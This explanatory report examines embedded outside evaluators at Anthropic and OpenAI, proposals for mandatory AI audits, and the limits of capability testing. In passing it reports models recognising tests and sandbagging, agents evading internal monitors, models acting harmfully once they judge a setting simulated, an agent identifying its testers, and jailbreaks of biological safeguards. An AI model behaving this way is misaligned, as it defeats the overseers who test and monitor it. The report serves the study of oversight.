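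On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every leading developer to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could check whether the developer was keeping its safety commitments. He made the proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay urging developers to improve their models more slowly, and said Anthropic would start immediately. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that the access would be permanent. Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's own safety documents run to hundreds of pages but have an obvious limit: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reads this as an admission that a long report can be incomplete.

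Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours and also promised employee-like access. On 29 September the leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Both companies had given outsiders access before, for shorter periods. They took part in METR's pilot assessment early in 2026, and a METR employee spent three weeks that spring trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring. Embedded evaluators work on site, and at Anthropic the arrangement has no announced end date.

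### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace in October. Their access is close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agent attacked. Evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish.

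On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. According to OpenAI, the four will assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The table compares three of the arrangements.

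| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models and from the way it develops them | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch behaviour such as deception and manipulation |
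| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team | Training, evaluations and internal use, within limits now in dispute | A handful of models, selected tests and records of earlier runs |
| Company's power over publication | Narrow redactions, no veto | Redactions and requests for delay | Redactions, and no published results about internal-only models |

METR has the most freedom to choose its questions at Anthropic, where its broad access lets it follow a surprising finding from one system to another. Evaluators at OpenAI start from a defined question and have to request further access if the answer lies elsewhere. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It plans to publish a list of what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed, which should at least show readers where it could not look.

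Financial dependence on developers is less of a problem than one might expect. Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies equipment and workspace. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, almost five times CAISI's funding for the year, though the commitments may cover a longer period. Developers can still influence evaluators by offering or withholding access to their models, since evaluators have little to study without it.

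OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce employees who come on site, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable, because evaluators can be targets. Attackers stole a METR access key for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed METR's public-facing infrastructure, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But a company could also use this power to exclude a difficult critic. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report.

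The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction in Transluce's terms. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and a dangerous finding would reach the board committee but not the public. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. If they are right, the public will learn less about the models that most concern insiders than about the models that are released.

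### The argument over OpenAI's pilot

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot because nobody was forcing OpenAI to run it, but argues that it falls short of what Altman promised in September. OpenAI says the pilot meets its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but suspects that OpenAI cites the accord because Altman's own promise was much stronger.

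Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to staff. Apollo can speak to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An engineer who wanted to tell Apollo that a reported test had never taken place would therefore have to do so with OpenAI's knowledge. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

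The dispute sharpened within three weeks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had announced that six people would examine four things:

- whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their alignment or controls
- whether evaluations can bring out such behaviour
- whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally
- whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it

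In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was now treating the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

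Meinke's complaint is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's reply. An assessment of one part of one model's training could show little about what happens during internal use, which Apollo had listed among its subjects. But the announcement also mentioned "scoped rules of access", which the two sides may have understood differently. Apollo could raise the matter publicly because it had negotiated the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. That right may prove as useful as some of the access, since without it Apollo might have had to publish a weak result without explaining why.

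### What evaluators can learn inside a company

Some risks depend on how a company uses its models, so testing a model alone cannot measure them. For example, developers use their models to write code and run experiments, and if this makes their research much faster, more dangerous models may arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor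 of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public report left out how close the estimate was and how uncertain the company felt, though its wording was not false. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

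An evaluator inside a company can also examine how it trains its models. In the summer of 2026 one researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent three weeks looking for gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. METR reported in October that they had found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitors. They also found that, when their work began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Nobody could have found this gap by questioning a finished model. The visit took place before the embedded programmes existed, so a short visit with deep access can be enough to answer a narrow question.

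On-site evaluators may also be able to check claims about pace. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. An outside tester would have to rely on his statement, but someone with access to the company's computing records could see when the training began.

Independent evaluators can also check whether the company ran the tests it reports. The transcripts would show how many commands the testers allowed the model, and whether they left out a more successful run. Transluce will do something similar with OpenAI's alignment tests, using many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. But OpenAI has agreed to show Transluce only "select" evaluations, so it may find that a test it sees is badly designed but could easily miss one that OpenAI ran and did not include.

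Even with access, evaluators can find the evidence hard to interpret. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" overstates what the science can currently do. A financial auditor compares accounts with agreed rules, whereas researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Even METR, which had extensive access at Anthropic, found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and the company's were very uncertain about it.

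Cotra proposes publishing the evidence so that more people can argue about it and develop standards. Anthropic's redactions make this difficult. The company told METR that they were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The safety concern is real, because an account of how to automate AI research would help less careful companies do the same. But secrecy also gives Anthropic a commercial advantage, and outsiders cannot tell which consideration decided a particular redaction. METR could at least publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. In its pilot with four companies that spring, METR had reported that the published text omitted almost nothing important to its conclusions.

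Access also does not guarantee that evaluators are skilled. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei's September essay cited bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees as a precedent, and Anthropic later compared METR's team with resident bank examiners. The comparison works for the daily routine, since both kinds of examiner work on site, read internal documents and can follow a problem over months, while a visitor would see it only at one point in time.

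METR lacks the authority of a federal bank examiner. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal agency that supervises national banks, has long kept resident examiners at the largest ones. Federal law lets its examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. A bank cannot remove them, and the agency can fine it or order it to change its practices. METR has none of these powers at Anthropic. It can publish its disagreement, but Anthropic can ignore it or end the arrangement.

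Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and too little independence. On independence, Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such close personal ties to the people under audit would normally have to withdraw.

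Gyges is right about authority, and the social ties deserve more attention than the companies give them. But METR has since published its disagreement with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold and told readers that Anthropic had redacted most of its best evidence, which counts against the flat "No". Publicity gives Anthropic a reason to listen, because ending the arrangement after a critical report would be embarrassing. It is unknown how strong that reason would be with a product worth billions of dollars at stake, since nobody has seen such a case.

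METR has an advantage over bank examiners in that it publishes its conclusions. Bank supervisors normally keep their examination findings confidential, partly to avoid frightening depositors. The EU's AI Office is the closest AI equivalent of a bank examiner because it has a legal right of access.

### Proposals to make outside testing compulsory

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) expects competition to spread good practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in it. OpenAI's pilot is decent evidence for this theory, because Altman made his promise hours after Amodei made his. It is also evidence of the theory's limits, because OpenAI matched Anthropic's announcement more closely than it matched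 the access. Amodei no longer relies on competition alone, and wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

Amodei's outline for a federal law has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace of development. VandeHei and Allen report that the speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The wait would give evaluators time to examine the new model. Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases.

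In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

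The numbers match California's definition of catastrophic risk, but "imminent" is a much stricter condition. A dangerous capability evaluation can show that a model is able to break into hospital networks, but not that someone is about to use it that way. Read strictly, the draft could leave the government unable to act on the kind of evidence that evaluators produce. It is unclear whether Amodei would attach the same condition to the power he proposed in November.

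Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman published their proposal on the same day as Amodei's essay. They argued for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with developers required to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. This would still be self-assessment unless someone other than the developer judged the proof. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, supported British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. The pact is the least specific of the three proposals on testing, although Burnham wants it to cover independent verification.

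In September, Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and other advocacy groups had asked for more in a letter to the Senate's leaders. They called for binding safety standards set by the government, not the companies, and for mandatory, independent audits of both models and the development process. They also wanted more examination of models before companies deploy them, internally as well as publicly, and asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. They accepted that the companies' voluntary commitments were progress, but wrote that these extend "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Apollo's dispute with OpenAI came less than three months after the letter.

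### Regulatory capture and the stalemate in Congress

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford. He wrote that assessments and audits are fixed costs that a large developer can spread over a single family of models, but that they would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use.

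Part of this objection depends on how Congress would write the law. California's SB 53 puts most of its duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A million-dollar audit of the kind Brundage and colleagues describe would cost a company of that size about 0.2% of its revenue, but could bankrupt a startup. A federal law with a similar threshold would spare the businesses Sacks mentions, though embedded evaluators and repeated audits would cost more than a single audit.

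Small models can be dangerous too, which is the harder problem. Safety advocates point to models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. A law that exempted small developers would miss some of these models, but a law that covered those developers would impose the costs Sacks describes. His charge also has some force for a reason he did not stress: Anthropic is drafting rules that would govern itself, and its draft sets a demanding test for government intervention. The groups that wrote to the Senate want mandatory audits as much as Amodei does, but they do not want companies to set the standards.

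Congress has passed none of these proposals, and by early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there was no new federal law. In the spring Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat, said he would not co-sponsor an AI bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte was preparing, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that Amodei's latest proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

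Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. Democratic leaders have joined calls for a bill, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that the White House may resist it. Trump told foreign leaders in November that his administration opposes "any form of robust regulation". Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a law on compulsory audits would need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

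## Limits that apply to every tester

A law requiring audits could stop developers from refusing access, but it would not make the tests more reliable. Developers, government institutes and embedded evaluators all have to interpret failed attempts, and the model they test may recognise the test or change before release. They differ in how well they can deal with these problems.

### What fifty failures prove

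In the example of the forty practice networks, the first team gave the model five attempts at each of the ten hard networks, and all fifty attempts failed. The model's chance of success could still be well above zero. If the chance is p on every attempt, and no attempt affects another, all fifty fail with probability (1 − p)^50. By convention, testers look for the value of p that would make such a run of failures a one-in-twenty event:

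(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

The true success rate could therefore be almost 6%. At that rate, a criminal who made 100 attempts with the model would have a more than 99% chance of getting in at least once. For any single network, where the team saw only five failures, the true rate could be as high as 45% by the same calculation.

It takes about 300 straight failures to lower this ceiling to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, puts the average cost of one long attempt at around $10. At that price, 300 attempts at each of the 71 tasks in AISI's cyber suite would cost more than $200,000 per model. A large developer could easily afford this, but a small public body that tests several companies' models would have to choose where to spend its money. AISI has released a tool that keeps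 running the tasks whose results are still uncertain and stops the others early.

The ceiling also applies only to the setup that the tester used. The first team could have repeated its runs for months without learning that the model would get into three of the hard networks with more commands and better tools. A failure may also come from the test itself. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* warns that tests of agents depend on many pieces of software, any of which may contain bugs.

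### How far scores rise with more effort

According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found in 2024 that better elicitation changed scores on some tasks more than a new model did. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software engineering tasks with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation.

Recent studies have focused on computing power, which testers usually limit by capping the number of tokens (fragments of words) a model can read and write. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger token budgets than published tests normally allow. The table shows how much the average score rose with the larger budget.

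| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
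| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Extra computing power does not help everywhere. The FrontierMath figure is also uncertain, because the team used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. Letting a model submit further answers raised scores on all five tests, by 6 to 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, further answers raised scores by about 25 points when the software showed the model whether each one was correct, and by about 9 points when it did not. This difference matters for hacking, because an attacker usually finds out at once whether a break-in has worked.

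Cyber test results seem especially sensitive to the token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only with 10 million tokens or more. No model completed its 32-step simulated attack on a company network with fewer than 30 million. AISI also estimates a "time horizon", the length of task, in human expert time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the most capable models, this rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, but even a much smaller rise could move a model across a danger threshold.

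Newer models gain more from large test budgets than older ones do. A test with a fixed, modest budget therefore underestimates the newest models most, and their dangers are still unknown. It also makes progress look slower than it is.

Developers are best equipped to close this gap because they own the computers and can train a model further to bring out a skill. Outside testers have less reason to stop early, since a high score for hacking does not delay a product of theirs. They can also try techniques that the developer's staff have not.

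### One model, four testers

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from April 2026, allows an unusually direct comparison of testers because OpenAI, the testing firm Irregular, AISI and CAISI all measured its hacking ability before release. OpenAI published the results together.

| Tester | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 simulated attack scenarios, 16 attempts at each | Succeeded at least once in 14 |
| Irregular | 11 long attack scenarios | Solved 7, with an average success rate of 26% |
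| AISI | Expert-level hacking tasks | Solved 67% on a single attempt and 90% within five |
| AISI | 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 1 success in 10 attempts |
| AISI | Attack on a simulated industrial control system | No success |
| CAISI | Hacking puzzles and finding software flaws | Better than earlier GPT models |

Much of the difference between OpenAI's success rate of 93% and AISI's 10% on the company network comes from the scoring. OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded, so AISI's single success in ten attempts would also have counted as a pass. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would pass a scenario about 97% of the time under OpenAI's scoring. Neither method is wrong. OpenAI's figure better reflects the threat from an attacker who can retry freely, while AISI's is closer for an attacker who sets off an alarm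 after one failure.

The testers agreed that GPT-5.5 was stronger than its predecessors but disagreed about how much stronger. CAISI's experts, working with the model by hand, saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.5 remained below its highest danger level, partly because the model failed to build a complete working attack on well-protected real software in the company's own multi-day test. That is compatible with AISI's view that the model might be able to attack small, poorly defended networks on its own. The outside tests were a better check on the trend in OpenAI's figures than on its judgement of the model's danger level.

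AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten attempts at the same 32-step attack. Chance alone could produce the difference between this result and the earlier one, which also came from ten attempts.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also score low, or behave well, because it has recognised that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness* and deliberate underperformance *sandbagging*. Either can mislead a tester who has done everything else correctly.

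In *EvalDetectBench*, a study by the research programme LASR Labs and AISI, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to judge which kind each record was. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than its predecessors.

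These scores measure how well models can tell tests from real use when researchers ask them to. They do not measure how often a model considers unprompted whether it is being tested, or whether its behaviour then changes. The choice of comparison records could also change which model looked most aware, because all the models tended to rate conversations produced by Claude models as more like real use.

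Apollo Research found that 22.1% of GPT-5.5's outputs showed moderate or stronger signs that the model had recognised, without being prompted, that it was in an alignment test. The figures for early versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex were 17.3% and 11.7%. Apollo also tested for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by giving the model an incentive to do badly. GPT-5.5 scored 99.6% on one test where it had an incentive to score below 50%. Apollo found no sandbagging by GPT-5.5 on these tasks, though it had found some in every earlier OpenAI model it evaluated on them.

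However, GPT-5.5 showed signs of having recognised the test in 52% of the samples with the incentive, compared with 0% of those without it. Some of its output called the exercise a test of sandbagging. Apollo therefore cannot tell whether the model would perform as honestly in a situation that it did not think was a test.

Models can also behave worse when they recognise a test. When Anthropic replayed AISI's July incident in simulation, Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They might behave better with real people, or they might one day mistake a real situation for a simulation.

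A model can recognise a test without writing that it has, so counting such statements gives only a minimum for how often this happens. Testers who can see inside the network can also look for evidence there. Li and colleagues cite several studies that found signals of evaluation awareness in models' internal activity, and others in which altering those signals changed safety-relevant behaviour. They also recommend comparing tests with real conversations from the same family of models. Outside testers who have only an interface lack both the internal activity and the conversations, which developers have.

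Outside testers have one advantage here, because they can build private tests that a developer has never seen and so cannot have trained its model on. But the test environment can still reveal who is running the test. In April 2026 AISI reported that an open-source agent running inside its closed test environment had worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its operators, despite precautions. Government testers therefore cannot assume that keeping their tasks secret will stop a model from recognising who is testing it.

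### Changes between test and release

Anthropic's Mythos Preview shows how much a model can change late in development. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed the 32-step network attack in three of ten attempts and failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system. AISI then received a newer checkpoint, which completed the network attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten.

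The difference between three and six successes in ten could again be luck, but other evidence points the same way. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that the earlier checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, while the version that Anthropic's partners received was much better at exploiting software flaws. Some commentators had concluded that Mythos Preview was nothing special, but their data, though good, came from the earlier version.

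Testers of GPT-5.5 had less of this problem. OpenAI gave AISI and CAISI a checkpoint that it described as representative of the launch version, along with one that refused fewer cyber requests. The testers still had to trust that the first checkpoint was representative. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says the company generally treats GPT-5.5's results as a good guide to GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses the same underlying model but more computing power for parallel attempts. Extra computing power can raise some scores considerably, so that assumption needs checking for each kind of task. OpenAI did test the Pro version separately for some risks.

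The filters around a model can matter as much as the model. OpenAI hired experts to get past GPT-5.5's protections against biological misuse, and with sustained effort they extracted harmful answers from the model itself. A separate program that screens for dangerous content caught the serious cases, and OpenAI reports that the final launch configuration blocked them. A tester who tested only the model would have found a weakness that users could not exploit.

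Only the developer knows about every change to a model as it happens. AISI learned how much Mythos Preview had improved because Anthropic gave it a second checkpoint, which a tester without a continuing relationship might never have received. Anyone with a customer account can partly make up for this by testing the product again after release, but the safeguards will hide some of what the model can do.

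### What deeper access costs

The best checks for sandbagging and hidden changes require access to a model's internals, which developers guard closely. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, maps the security risks of sharing that access. Its Access–Risk Matrix, based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, rates how much different kinds of access contribute to different security risks. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" that the access makes the attack noticeably easier, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. The table shows five of the matrix's eight risks, with a dash where the matrix gives no rating.

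| What the tester can reach | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Internals, to read | High | – | Medium | High | – |
| Internals, to change | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| System settings | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
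| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High | – |
| Test data and results | – | Low | Medium | High | – |
| Tools and connections | – | – | Medium | – | High |
| Servers | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Every kind of access in the table carries some risk. Even a tester who can only send prompts could collect enough answers to train an imitation, so theft is rated "medium" in the top row. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access overall, because someone could remove safeguards or plant a backdoor that affects every later user. Testers can reduce that danger by working on a separate copy that the developer never releases.

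The matrix includes risks nobody has yet seen in practice, and its ratings are expert judgements that RUSI describes as indicative. Google supported the project, and developers have an interest in emphasising the dangers of access. But some of the dangers are real. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and its full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

RUSI did not consider government testers, although a thief would gain just as much from stealing weights from a government server. Intelligence agencies have long experience of protecting secrets, but they also attract the most capable spies. A developer's own testers add the least risk, since the company already has the weights and its staff already work with them. This supports self-assessment, but it is a stronger argument for keeping the weights on the developer's servers than for denying outsiders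 access to them.

Hurel and colleagues recommend precautions such as passwords that expire automatically, logs of testers' sessions, security screening of staff, and secure environments from which nobody can export files. They want developers to see these measures as making outside evaluation possible. However, some would interfere with a good test. One example is session logs that the developer can read, which the European Commission can order a company to switch off.

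### Time and staff

Testing has to fit between one release and the next. The study by McFadyen and colleagues covers ten models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between August 2025 and April 2026. One team spending the EU code's guideline of 20 business days on each would have needed 200 business days, and those nine months had about 195. The 200 days do not include testing any models from Google, Meta, xAI or Chinese developers. Outside testers often get much less than 20 days per model.

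Larger budgets also produce more material to check. Five attempts at each of AISI's 71 cyber tasks produce 355 records per model, some of them very long. Testers can't rely on pass rates alone, because two models can have the same score even if one is more prone to disruptive actions or false reports of success. AISI has released software that helps staff follow an agent's work and decide which parts to read closely, but a person still has to judge that work.

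Tests also become too easy as models improve. AISI's cyber suite contains only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, so the suite could no longer measure the limits of the model's abilities. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, a rate that would increase it about sixfold in a year. Writing tasks that stay difficult takes experts a long time, and AISI has timed human experts on only a little over a third of its existing tasks.

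Developers have the most staff and can start testing while a model is still in training. They also decide the release date, and the engineers who run the tests may be needed to finish the product. AISI's specialists have to cover many companies' models and several kinds of danger, and CAISI has to do the same with far fewer people. Embedded evaluators can start as early as the developer does, which gives them months instead of days, but their teams are small.
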